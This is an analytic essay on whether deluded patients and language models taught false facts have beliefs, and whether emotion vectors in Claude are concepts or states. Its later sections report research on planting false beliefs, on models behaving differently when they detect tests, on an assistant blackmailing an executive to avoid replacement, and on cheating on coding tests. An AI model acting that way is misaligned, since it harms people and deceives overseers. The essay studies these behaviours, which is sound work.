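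### Whether believers have to be mostly rational

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett held versions of interpretivism, the view that a person has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of their behaviour. Davidson noticed that we can't learn what people believe from their words unless we know what the words mean, and we can't learn what the words mean without knowing something about what people believe. An interpreter therefore has to start by assuming that the speaker is mostly rational and mostly right, as Steglich-Petersen explains in *Against essential mental normativity again*. Davidson called this assumption the principle of charity. Dennett started with how we predict behaviour. We work out what someone in a given position ought to believe and want, and expect them to act accordingly. He applied the same method to chess computers.

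The principle of charity seems to favour taking DS at his word, even though his belief is strange, because interpretivists require only that a believer be rational on the whole. We could make his claim sound more reasonable by supposing that by "my father" he meant something like "the father I feel close to". But he used the phrase in the ordinary way when he said that his father might be paying the man. If we reinterpret the phrase in the strange sentence, we have to reinterpret it in the sensible ones too, and he makes less sense overall.

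The affectionate husband is harder to interpret. His words make sense if he thinks his wife has gone, but he behaves as if he thinks she is there. Dennett could say that neither interpretation is uniquely correct, because having a belief is just fitting a useful pattern.

Zangwill doubts that interpretation explains what beliefs are. If interpreters detect beliefs much as we see physical objects, then beliefs have a nature of their own, and we still need to know what it is. If they don't, it is unclear what makes one interpretation possible and another not. Those who hold that delusions are beliefs object more simply to strict requirements of rationality. Healthy people also hold on to beliefs despite strong evidence against them, and nobody concludes that they lack those beliefs.

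Bayne and Pacherie try to avoid the problem by defining belief in terms of dispositions. *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief* objects that this helps only if which states count as beliefs depends largely on everyday norms about how believers should think and behave. It argues that, by those norms, deluded people don't believe their delusions.

### Norms that nobody has to obey

Zangwill would reject that last step, because on his account people can have an attitude without following its norms, just as burglars have a duty not to steal even though they steal. A husband who believes his wife is missing and wants her back rationally ought to look for her, but he may still believe she is missing if he does nothing. Zangwill's claim is about attitudes such as belief and fear, so he need not say that content alone obliges anyone to do anything.

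This explains why the husband's inaction seems strange. If he were only imagining that his wife had gone, staying at home would not be irrational. But we can't use the norm to decide whether he believes it or only imagines it, because we have to know that before we know whether the norm applies. On Zangwill's preferred version of the view, each attitude has an underlying nature that explains why certain norms apply to it. He doesn't say what belief's nature is, so his account doesn't settle whether the husband believes it.

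In *The Unruly Mind*, Schnurr (2017) argues more generally that norms are bad at separating beliefs from other states. The rules of tennis help define a serve, but people invented tennis. Schnurr finds it more natural to compare belief with boiling, a state a liquid can be in regardless of any rules.

Steglich-Petersen has two objections to the idea that attitudes are essentially normative. Both start from the principle that a judgement about what is good, or what ought to be, needs support from something other than another such judgement. If I call a car good, I should be able to mention a fact that makes it good, such as its efficient engine. So if "he believes his wife is an impostor" were a normative judgement, a psychiatrist who made it would need to be ready to say what makes it true. But the psychiatrist needs only evidence, such as what the patient says. The patient's words don't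 make it true that he has the belief, just as a footprint on a beach doesn't make it true that someone walked there.

The other objection is that we often support the claim that someone is irrational just by saying what they believe, for example that they have two contradictory beliefs. These statements about their beliefs must then be free of normative judgements, or they could not provide the kind of support the principle requires.

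The philosopher Daniel Laurier answered that one normative judgement can support another. For example, "We ought to let in some fresh air" is a good reason to say we ought to open the window. Steglich-Petersen replies that such support isn't enough, because the principle also requires something non-normative, and we often need only a person's attitudes to judge them irrational.

Zangwill agrees that saying what someone believes is not a normative judgement, but holds that norms follow from it. So he rejects, at least for rationality, the rule usually credited to David Hume that no "ought" follows from an "is". He thinks the rule holds in ethics. But he also thinks that if Ann is angry with Bob and doesn't believe that Bob has wronged her, we can deduce that she is irrational.

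Steglich-Petersen accepts the deduction for the sake of argument but questions whether its conclusion is normative. Perhaps calling Ann irrational only describes how her attitudes clash. Calling a belief irrational might likewise mean that it was formed in a way unlikely to lead to the truth. If so, Hume's rule survives, but attitudes are no longer essentially normative in any interesting sense. Zangwill needs to give some reason to think rationality is an exception to the rule, although Steglich-Petersen admits he hasn't proved that it isn't one.

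### Mad pain

Functionalists define mental states by their typical causes and effects. Pain, for example, is roughly the state that injury causes and that makes people cry out and try to stop it. If every pain had to fit this description, nobody could have a pain with different effects. The argument that delusions are not beliefs similarly assumes that every belief must have the typical effects of belief.

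In his 1980 paper *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*, David Lewis imagined a man whose pain is very unlike ours. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes the pain, which makes him think about mathematics, cross his legs and snap his fingers. He has no wish to get rid of it. Lewis thought such a man was possible and really would be in pain. He also imagined a Martian with no neurons. When someone pinches the Martian's skin, small cavities in its feet fill with fluid, and it does everything a person in pain would do. Lewis thought the Martian could be in pain too.

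Lewis's definition allows for both:

X is in pain if and only if X is in the state that plays the role of pain in the appropriate population.

Suppose that in humans the firing of certain nerve cells usually plays this role. The madman is in pain because those cells are firing in him, even though their firing has odd causes and effects. The Martian is in pain because the filling of the cavities plays that role in Martians.

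Whether a creature is in pain then depends on which population is appropriate. Lewis said the population should preferably include us, since pain is our concept, and should preferably include the sufferer, who should preferably not be exceptional in it. It should also be a natural kind, such as a species. The human species meets these conditions for the madman, except that he is exceptional in it, and the Martian species meets them for the Martian, except that it leaves us out. Lewis denied that a creature could be in pain if it was mad, unlike us, and the only one of its kind.

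We could treat Capgras delusion as a mad belief. Suppose the husband's delusion is the same kind of inner state as his belief that it is Tuesday. In most people, states of that kind respond to evidence and guide action. His state would then be a belief because of what such states do in other people, and it should make him look for his wife in the sense that beliefs of this sort usually would. This "should" involves no rational norms, and is closer to the one in "the bus should be here by ten" than to the one in "you should keep your promises". It also differs from Zangwill's "should", which would still apply if everybody ignored it. If nearly everyone stopped acting on states of this kind, then on Lewis's account it would no longer be true that those states should guide action, or even that they were beliefs.

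The husband is exceptional among human beings, but perhaps not among people who developed Capgras delusion after a brain injury. If Stone and Young are right, such patients typically don't act on the delusion, and in that population the husband's state may not play the role of belief. Lewis would presumably prefer the human species, since it includes us and is a natural kind. But a syndrome with a single underlying cause might also be a natural kind, and the husband would not be exceptional among people who have it. Lewis's considerations give no exact way to weigh these advantages.

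The account also depends on the delusion being the same kind of inner state as an ordinary belief. Miyazono and Bortolotti note that cognitive scientists usually assume that the same mechanisms produce both. If the mechanisms behind imagination produced the delusion instead, Lewis's method would classify it as a mad imagining, one that led Davies to go to court. Researchers could in principle find out which mechanisms produce it, but they would first have to know what beliefs and imaginings are like in the brain.

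Another option is to judge beliefs by their selected function, meaning what they evolved to do, instead of by what is typical. A delusion could then be a belief that fails to perform that function, even if most beliefs failed in the same way. One problem is deciding which period of the past counts, since different periods may have favoured different effects. Schnurr thinks this approach has the same basic problem as other normative theories, because it still defines belief partly by a standard.

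### A desire for coffee that is about horses

So far it has seemed possible to agree on what the delusion is about and then ask whether it is a belief. Many philosophers treat these as separate questions. Schwarz's *Mental content and functional role* attributes to Fodor and Dretske the view that a state's causes and effects make it a belief or a desire, while something else, such as its causal links to the environment or its evolutionary purpose, determines its content.

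Schwarz thinks a state's role can't leave its content open. A state that plays the role of a desire for coffee makes you do whatever you believe will get you coffee. If the role left the content open, that state's content could be that horses can fly. But the state wouldn't be a desire that horses can fly, because it wouldn't make you try to bring that about. For similar reasons, it wouldn't be a belief or a hope that they can. It also wouldn't be a desire for coffee, because its content would be about horses. Schwarz concludes that no such state exists, and that the best explanation is that a state's role limits what it can be about.

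Behaviour may limit content only loosely. In Robert Stalnaker's example, Mary plays the cello at three in the morning to annoy her neighbour Fred. Like Tom and Dick with their two Ikes, Mary and an exact double on another planet could behave alike but have different men in mind. Stalnaker drew the stronger conclusion that we can learn nothing about content from behaviour. Schwarz replies that most combinations of beliefs and desires would not make sense of her playing the cello at that hour.

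Mad pain suggests a qualification. Suppose that a certain brain state makes nearly everyone look for water, but after an injury it makes one man look for coffee. We might reasonably say that he has a desire for water with the wrong effects. If the state made everyone look for coffee, we could hardly call it a desire for water. So a state's content may be limited by its typical effects, even if its effects in one person are very different. Millikan's theory allows something similar, because it derives a desire's content from what the desire brought about on past occasions when it performed its function.

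For the affectionate husband, then, the content is open to question as well as the attitude. Perhaps he believes that his wife no longer feels like his wife. That is probably true if he lacks the usual response to her face, and it would give him no reason to search for her or be unkind to her. It would explain nearly everything he does except his claim that the woman is someone else. A doctor could test this by asking him whether the woman remembers their wedding. He should say yes if he only means that she feels different. If he thinks she is an impostor, he should say that she wasn't there, or explain how she found out about it.

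## Language models taught false facts: whether they believe them

A doctor who wanted to know whether the affectionate husband believed that his wife had gone could only question him and watch what he did. Researchers can gather more evidence from a language model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next word of a text. They can teach it a false claim, ask it hundreds of questions related to the claim, and record every number it computes as it answers. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims to find out whether the models came to believe them or merely learned to repeat them.

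The answer has practical uses. For example, a model may behave better when it detects a safety test, so testers might want it to believe the situation is real.

### How to plant a false fact

Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download and retrain. Slocum and colleagues call nine of the claims egregious because they contradict basic knowledge. These included the claims that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and that Western intelligence agencies invented the Berlin Wall. Five were subtler technical falsehoods, for example that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Another five were false accounts of events from before the model's training data ended, for example that Kansas voters approved a 2022 abortion amendment that they actually rejected. The remaining five were about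 later events, which the training data didn't cover. One was that the Syrian government crushed the uprising that actually overthrew it in December 2024.

The simplest way to plant a claim is to put it in the prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, which leaves the network unchanged. Another model wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each claim, and the researchers used the most effective one. They also tried AlphaEdit, which changes the network's weights directly. It finds where the network links a subject to a property, such as cakes to a baking temperature, and links the subject to a different property instead. AlphaEdit works best on short statements, so the researchers had to break each claim into many of them.

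The most laborious method was to train Llama to predict the text of 40,000 documents that took the claim for granted. Another model wrote these documents, which included news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and began every invented document with the same marker. Without these precautions, the trained models often mentioned the planted claim where it was irrelevant. For example, a model that had learned a false story about a drug for motor neurone disease might bring up the drug while advising someone on a career in health policy.

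### What a belief about cakes should do

Someone who believes that cakes bake at 450°F should use that belief in related tasks as well as state it. Slocum and colleagues asked the models to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. The claim affects the estimate only indirectly, because heat affects how long an oven lasts. Another model classified each answer as fitting the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out answers it classified as unclear.

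The researchers also challenged the claims. They warned the models that their recent training had included something false and told them to answer from common sense. They asked the models to find the falsehood in a passage that stated the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. They also used probes to check whether the network's internal activity for the planted claims resembled its activity for facts it had already learned.

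In effect, these tests compare the prescribed role of a belief with the actual causal role of whatever the researchers had planted.

| What one would expect of a belief | Claim in the prompt | Edited weights | Training on documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| it affects distant tasks and estimates | yes, but less for egregious claims | mostly no | yes, but less for egregious claims |
| it survives challenges | mostly no | mostly no | yes, except for some egregious claims |
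| it looks like a known truth to an ordinary probe | yes, except for the most egregious claims | mostly no | yes, except for the most egregious claims |
| it looks like a known truth to a stricter probe | no | no | only for the most plausible claims |

Training on documents worked best, and it could change a model's answers to distantly related questions. Models that had learned a false law of gravity gave different estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Success also depended on how plausible the claim was to begin with. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the variation in most of the results.

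The researchers chose surprising events from after the training data ended, and the false version was usually that nothing surprising had happened. The original model therefore often gave answers that fitted the false version before being taught it, so these results need to be interpreted with some care.

### Challenges, evidence and pretence

Whether a model should give up a belief when challenged depends on how good the argument against the belief is. Holding on to a claim is not in itself a sign of good reasoning. DS, the man who thought an impostor had replaced his father, also held on to his claim.

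In the debate about Kansas, the opposing model argued that a vote of 52 to 48 per cent was too narrow to have changed the law so quickly. This is a poor argument, because a narrow majority is still a majority. The model that had learned the false result from documents continued to defend it, as someone who believed it reasonably might, but the model given the same result in its prompt eventually apologised for an account that did not make sense.

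Better evidence had more effect. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the trained models gave up many of their planted claims. The original model was about as easily persuaded to give up things it knew when the search returned a detailed account of the falsehood. If giving way to a search result showed that the trained models didn't believe the planted claims, it would also show that the original model didn't believe much of what it knew.

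The trained models may also have been only playing along. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told the original model to pretend that a claim was true. On direct questions it did about as well as a model trained on documents, but it did much worse when they also told it to examine its own reasoning. In invented situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often, while the trained models mostly kept to the subtle claims and the false accounts of earlier events. This is some of the best evidence that those claims had become beliefs, since a model that was only pretending should stop when someone could get hurt.

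A further experiment separated belief from pretence during training. The researchers trained a model on conversations that instructed it to pretend a claim was true. When they removed the instructions, the model stopped asserting the claim. The training had included the same false content, but had apparently taught the model to pretend.

A belief should respond to the reliability of its source, but the planted states responded mostly to repetition and consistency, which makes them look less like beliefs. In another version of the experiment, every invented document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. When asked, the models could easily identify such a document as false. Yet training on these documents planted all but the egregious claims about as well as training on documents without the notice. It also made little difference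 whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none.

### The model that uses an inverse cube and rejects it

Newton's law makes the gravitational force between two masses, m₁ and m₂, depend on the square of the distance r between them. The planted law replaces the square with a cube:

Newton's law: F = Gm₁m₂ / r²
planted law: F = Gm₁m₂ / r³

Under Newton's law of gravity, doubling the distance between two planets cuts the force between them to a quarter. Slocum and colleagues report that a model trained on a false law, under which the force falls to an eighth, uses that law to solve physics problems. But when they show the model a passage that states the false law and ask what is wrong with it, the model can identify the law as the error.

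If the model believes the planted law, its answers to the problems are as expected, but the belief fails to have its proper effect on the criticism. If it believes Newton's law, the criticism is as expected, but the belief fails to have its proper effect on the answers. People sometimes show a similar split. Someone who has recently moved may write their old address on a form but notice the mistake as soon as a friend asks them to check it. We would say they know their new address and wrote the old one out of habit.

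However, the request for criticism implies that the passage contains a falsehood. A student who believed the planted law might also pick it out if a teacher insisted that the page contained an error. The models also found somewhat more errors when the researchers attributed the passage to a different model. A useful control would be to show the trained model a passage with Newton's law and ask the same question. If it picked out that law too, its criticism of the planted law would be little evidence of disbelief.

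Another test gives some reason to think that the criticism does reflect the model's knowledge. The researchers gave models full accounts of both the false claim and the truth, and asked which was more likely. When the false claim was egregious, the models trained on documents usually did not rate it as more likely. Their training had evidently not erased their earlier knowledge. Perhaps they kept both laws, and the kind of request determined which one they used.

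### Truth probes

To look for signs of belief inside the network, Slocum and colleagues used truth probes, which are probes for whether a statement is true. At a chosen layer, the activity is a long list of numbers, h. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and turns the total into a probability:

probability that the statement is true = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probe sorts its examples correctly. The weights then define a direction in the model's activity, with true statements towards one end and false statements towards the other.

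The examples were 200 statements that put something in the right or wrong category, such as a Colombian airline under "company" or "plant". The researchers then applied the probe to the planted claims and counted a success when it classed the false claim as true and the real fact as false. Models trained on documents passed for most claims. Models that only had the claim in their prompt did too, although they often abandoned it when challenged. So this kind of probe may detect what a model is treating as true in the current conversation, whether or not the model would maintain it when challenged.

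Such probes may also not detect truth at all. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes an early probe that learned from affirmative statements and failed on statements containing "not". Later work found one direction that generalises to new topics and another that depends on whether a statement is affirmative or negative. But in most sets of examples, the true statements are also the ones that experts accept, so a probe that detected expert agreement would score nearly the same as one that detected truth. This matters for planted claims because the invented documents often say that experts accept them. The story about cakes, for instance, is about what professional bakers recommend.

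Slocum and colleagues also devised a harder test. They used invented documents to plant 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics on which they had planted nothing. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. Because the true claims also came from invented documents, the probe could not succeed merely by detecting that a claim came from one.

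This probe identified most of the planted falsehoods. But when the model was trained on documents, the probe missed all the claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues take an accurate probe to suggest that the model still "knows" the truth, and a high error rate to suggest that it genuinely believes the falsehood.

Neither inference is safe. A difference in the model's activity may not indicate disbelief, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers found that a probe of this kind responded to features connected with false statements and hypothetical situations, and to whether something was normal or surprising. The invented documents used words such as "unexpected" far more often than ordinary web pages do. A person may likewise believe two facts but remember one as surprising and the other as common knowledge.

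The probe's failure to detect a falsehood doesn't prove that the model believes it either. The model had never read about the fall of the Syrian government, so it had no knowledge that a false account could contradict. The probe could also detect only a single direction in the network's activity, and the network might mark the claims as doubtful in a more complicated way.

### A false fact in a tag

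Training a separate model for each claim takes time and money. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make a single model believe whatever appeared in a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document's claim in the tag, and then put new claims in the tag.

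The study's belief rate is the proportion of answers that act on a claim without mentioning where it came from. For simple questions about new claims, the rate was 0.09 in the original model. It rose to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Given a tag stating that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, a trained model calculated that the company was 28 years old in 2023 and wrote in its reasoning that it remembered the date.

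These beliefs, if they are beliefs, are weaker than those that come from training a model on a single claim. In one test, the user asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative sources contradicted it, and the model with the tag gave up its claim more often than models trained on that claim alone. A larger and newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the claim in about 90 per cent of its answers, but it was mostly following the tag openly, since at most 20 per cent of its answers acted on the claim without citing the prompt.

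Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the smaller model for using the claim without mentioning the tag. The belief rate rose, but after this training it was weaker evidence of belief, because the model might have learned only to stop naming its source. So they also used a method that translates activity in the network's middle layers into words. Terms such as "false" and "wrong" came up often when the original model had a false claim in the tag, but in the trained models they came up about as rarely as for true claims.

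That is evidence against one kind of pretence, in which the model uses the claim while registering that it is false, but it doesn't rule out others. An actor absorbed in a part may not be thinking that the lines are untrue, and still doesn't believe them. The researchers are cautious about claims concerning the model's own situation, such as whether it is being tested. For these they measured only behaviour, which they say cannot by itself distinguish a model that believes such a claim from one that is going along with it.

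*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports training models on invented documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. The models' attitudes changed on questions directly about these subjects, but not on loosely related questions or practical tasks. The documents concerned matters of opinion at least as much as fact, so this result doesn't contradict the one about cakes. But it suggests that teaching a model a false fact about ovens is easier than changing what it treats as important.

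### Four views of machine belief

For an interpretivist, the gravity model's behaviour is all the evidence needed to decide which law it believes, but that behaviour supports two conflicting answers. Davidson's principle of charity would favour ascribing belief in Newton's law, because that makes the model right more often. Its many answers to the physics problems would then be unexplained lapses. Dennett could say that "it believes the planted law" is a useful description for predicting the model's homework but a poor one for predicting its criticism, and that there is no further question about which law it really believes.

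Schwitzgebel says that many deluded patients are in between believing and not believing, and he would presumably say the same of the gravity model. This seems a fair description, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to rely on a planted claim, who needs to know which of a believer's dispositions the model lacks.

Slocum and colleagues also treat belief as a matter of degree, which they call belief depth. Degrees are useful for comparing methods, but a single score could hide the split. A model that used the planted law in a random half of its answers would get the same score as one that used it in every physics problem and never in criticism. The second model is far more predictable, and there is a better case that it has two stable states, which different requests bring out.

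For philosophers who think that belief requires suitable inner representations, Friedman and Duede list four criteria that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed for language models. Representations that count as beliefs should generally be true, be consistent with one another, work in the same way across different subjects, and guide what the system does. The planted law guides the model's calculations, but it is false and conflicts with the law the model relies on when it criticises the passage. One false belief doesn't rule out calling a system's representations beliefs, because the accuracy criterion applies to them as a group. The inconsistency is a bigger problem if both laws are active in the same conversation than if they never are.

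Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, conclude that language models have inner representations. Their evidence includes a small network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes of its activity could identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But they argue that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and that nobody has yet shown whether language models have these. On this view, the gravity model could represent the planted law without believing it. Answers that change with the form of the request would count against belief because they suggest that the model's dispositions are unstable.

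Friedman and Duede think researchers have relied too much on looking inside the network. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A defence lawyer may accept in court that a client is innocent, and plan the whole case around it, without believing it. The philosopher Michael Bratman held that acceptance can vary with a person's practical situation, while belief should stay the same across situations and respond to evidence. A truth probe could easily give the same reading for both. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the stakes or the evidence and see how behaviour changes.

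By this standard, the planted law looks more like something the model accepts to solve problems, while the claims that survived the threat of harm look more like beliefs. The tagged claims are harder to place, since Sutradhar and Roger chose their training method so that a claim would have its effects only while it was in the tag. Acceptance works this way, but a person's beliefs can also be short-lived, as when someone misreads a departure board and believes for a minute that the train is late.

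Friedman and Duede also mention philosophers who think human belief is fragmented, so that different situations can bring out different beliefs in the same person. The gravity model might likewise believe both laws, one when calculating and the other when checking. To support this over mere acceptance, researchers would have to find that the model's reliance on each law responds to evidence in the setting where it uses that law. For example, they could show the model measurements of planetary orbits before giving it a physics problem, and see whether it switched to the inverse-square law.

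Their case for starting with behaviour is convincing for the ordinary probes, which gave the same result for prompted and trained models that later behaved very differently. The case is weaker when someone has trained a model to produce the behaviour that the test measures. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded their model for not mentioning the tag, so the fact that it didn't mention it was no longer much of a clue, and they needed evidence from inside the network.

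### Gravity, or texts about gravity

Someone who holds any of these views could accept that the model has a state whose content is the planted law and still leave open whether that content is about gravity. Language models learn mostly from text. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the first stage of training rewards a model for predicting plausible continuations, not directly for representing the world. They still think there is strong evidence that models do represent the world, perhaps because doing so helps them predict text.

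The philosopher Iwan Williams has argued that patterns inside a model represent something outside it only if they match its structure and the match helps explain how the model succeeds at a task. It is unclear whether a system that only receives and produces text has any task where a match with the world beyond text would help explain its success. If its only task is to predict words, the match with other words may explain all of its success.

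This problem is more serious for planted claims. Physics books contain Newton's law because physicists measured how gravity behaves, so a state that helps a model predict those books is connected to gravity through them. The invented documents contain the planted law because another model was told to write it. Training kept the resulting state because it helped predict the documents. If Millikan's reasoning about the toad's prey detector applies here, the content of the documents explains that success, and gravity's actual behavior plays no part. The state might then mean "texts like these give an inverse cube law", which is true. The mistake would come later, when the model used this fact about documents to calculate the force on a planet.

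But a pupil whose textbook has a misprint ends up with a false belief about gravity, not a true belief about the textbook. She already has the concepts of gravity, distance and a cube, and the misprint only leads her to combine them wrongly. A model trained on the planted law could likewise have a false belief about gravity, if its earlier training gave it concepts of gravity and distance. Its changed estimates about distant planets give this reading some support, because the model applied the law to a subject other than the law itself. But that support is limited, since some of the 40,000 documents may well have discussed planets.

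Calling the state "a belief that gravity follows an inverse cube" also suggests abilities that nobody has tested. We would expect a person with that belief to be surprised by a table of orbits that fits Newton's law, and to be able to say roughly how they came to hold it. A model could use the formula without doing either. Even the label on a probe depends partly on the researcher. Friedman and Duede note that probes of the Othello network gave very different results when researchers labelled the squares by whose turn it was, instead of as black or white.

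## Emotion vectors in a language model: concepts of emotion or emotional states

A model that uses a planted law of gravity may believe the law or only go along with it. Similarly, a pattern of inner activity associated with an emotion may be an emotional state or a concept of the emotion. In a test by the AI company Anthropic, a language model plays an email assistant at an invented company. The model learns from the emails that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair, and it sometimes blackmails him. As it settles on blackmail, a pattern associated with the word "desperate" grows stronger. The same pattern appears earlier, when the model reads emails in which the executive begs a colleague to keep quiet. The pattern might be a concept of desperation that the model applies first to the executive and then to the assistant,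 or it might be the model's own desperation.

### Finding the vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models. They listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write short stories in which a character feels each one. They used 100 topics and 12 stories per topic, which gave 1,200 stories for every emotion. They then fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activity from the 50th token onwards, when the emotion should be clear. (A token is a word or part of one.) The vector for an emotion e is

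v_e = average activity for stories about e − average activity across all the emotions

The subtraction removes what the stories have in common. The researchers also recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral conversations and removed the main directions in which that activity varied. The result is a direction in the model's activity, like the one a truth probe finds.

Each vector became active on passages that fitted its emotion, in documents the researchers had not used to find the vectors. More informative tests changed only a number in the prompt, so emotional vocabulary could not explain any change in the vectors' activity. For example, raising X from a safe dose to a deadly one in "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain" made the "afraid" vector more active and the "calm" vector less active.

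In another prompt, the user feels "really great" after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector is more active in the later layers for the larger dose, even while the model is still processing the cheerful message. Sofroniew and colleagues think the vector reflects the model's assessment of the situation, in which case it is accurate. If it stood for the user's feelings, it would misrepresent a happy person as terrified.

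In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the extraction on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Claude again wrote the stories. In both models, the main difference among the vectors correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, at 0.72 in Gemma and 0.81 in Claude. But a vector's label is only a rough guide to what activates it. Most of the passages that activated Gemma's "desperate" vector most strongly had no relevant emotional content, and one came from a patent for a combustion engine.

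### What steering changed

To find out whether the vectors affect what Claude does, Sofroniew and colleagues gave it a list of 64 activities, two at a time, and asked which it preferred. They turned the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (r = −0.74).

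The researchers then steered the model by adding a vector to its internal activations while it read half of the activities, but not the other half. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points raises an activity's chance of being chosen over a previously equal one from 50 to about 77 per cent. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering closely followed the earlier correlation between the vector and the scores (r = 0.85).

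So the vectors affect the model's preferences, but the result doesn't show that steering put the model in a good mood. The researchers added the "blissful" vector only where the model was reading about an activity, which may have led it to represent that activity as blissful. Someone can choose a holiday because it sounds blissful without feeling any bliss while choosing. A general good mood should also have made the unsteered activities more attractive, but the steered activities became more attractive relative to them.

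Steering had more striking effects on misconduct. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, reports that an early version of the model chose blackmail 22 per cent of the time across a set of similar scenarios. The released version rarely does so. Steering the early version with "desperate" raised the rate, and steering it with "calm" lowered it. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) gives the rate as 72 per cent when the model was steered towards "desperate" and away from "calm", and zero when it was steered the other way.

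The researchers also gave the model coding tasks that it could not complete honestly. One required it to add up a list of numbers faster than any general method allowed, but the test lists shared a property that made a shortcut possible. The "desperate" vector was weak during the first attempt, rose after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the cheat passed the tests. Steering with "desperate" and steering away from "calm" increased cheating by similar amounts, while steering with "calm" reduced it. The model had outbursts in capital letters when steered away from "calm", but its written reasoning sometimes stayed composed when it cheated under "desperate" steering.

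*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering also changed the output of much smaller models, some with as few as 124 million parameters. But any large enough disturbance can change what a model does, so Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, compared emotion vectors with random directions in two small Qwen models. They removed the activity along eight emotion vectors, and then removed random parts of the activity of matching size. When the models judged whether tweets were positive or negative, removing the emotional part reduced accuracy by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing a random part. The difference was smaller for film reviews and could have been due to chance. They conclude that the effects are real for tweets but do not establish a uniquely emotional mechanism.

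### Two ascriptions compared

The table lists what to expect of the "desperate" vector if it is a concept of desperation, and what to expect if it is the model's own desperation.

| | A concept of desperation | The model's own desperation | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should activate it | anything to which desperation is relevant | a predicament of the model's own | the executive's pleading emails, and the model's repeated failures |
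| How long it should last | as long as desperation matters to the passage | roughly as long as the predicament | it rises and falls with the passage |
| Whose situation it should track | that of anyone the text is about | the model's, or that of the assistant it plays | the executive's, then the assistant's |
| What it should cause | good predictions of what desperate people say and do | efforts to escape, and a narrower focus on doing so | more blackmail and cheating; effects on focus are untested |

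The evidence about whose situation the vectors track favours the view that they represent concepts of emotion rather than emotional states. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's feelings differ from those one would expect in the reply. In one, a user has had chest pains for weeks but is sure they are nothing serious. The vectors' activity at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation with their activity just before the reply (r = 0.11), and the latter predicted the reply's emotional content much better. The vectors had apparently switched from tracking the user's emotion to tracking the assistant's. The researchers also found that the model uses one set of vectors for whoever is speaking and another for the other party, whether the speaker is the user, the assistant or a character in a story.

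The evidence about duration supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. In the blackmail test, activation of the "desperate" vector returned to normal once the model went back to sending routine emails. The researchers found no persistent activity that corresponded to an emotional state of the assistant. According to Hollowell, they also trained a probe to detect a character's long-term emotional state, but it responded to passages with little emotional content and barely reacted to ordinary documents.

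Sofroniew and colleagues point out that a model of this type can draw on its activity on earlier tokens when needed, so it could keep track of an emotion without keeping any vector active. But a nurse can keep track of a patient's pain by reading the chart every morning, without being in pain. Drawing on earlier activity would support desperation in the model itself only if that activity kept affecting what the model did about its predicament, and not just how it described the assistant.

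Steering helps less than one might expect in deciding whether the model has concepts of emotion or emotional states. A novelist who understands desperation will make a desperate character do rash things. The model writes the assistant's words as a novelist writes a character's, but an assistant with access to an email account can send a real blackmail letter. A concept that helps the model write a desperate assistant could therefore cause real blackmail. Cheating while sounding calm doesn't settle the matter either, because a person can hide desperation and a novelist can write a character who does.

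The two ascriptions also imply different mistakes. If the vector is a concept of an emotion, the model makes a mistake when it applies the concept to someone who doesn't have that emotion. If the vector is an emotional state, it may not be the kind of thing that can be true or false. Zare (2026) argues in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that emotions have no direct counterpart to the accuracy of a belief, and that the closest thing is whether the emotion is appropriate. When a man panics at a noise he knows is harmless, for example, his panic is inappropriate rather than false.

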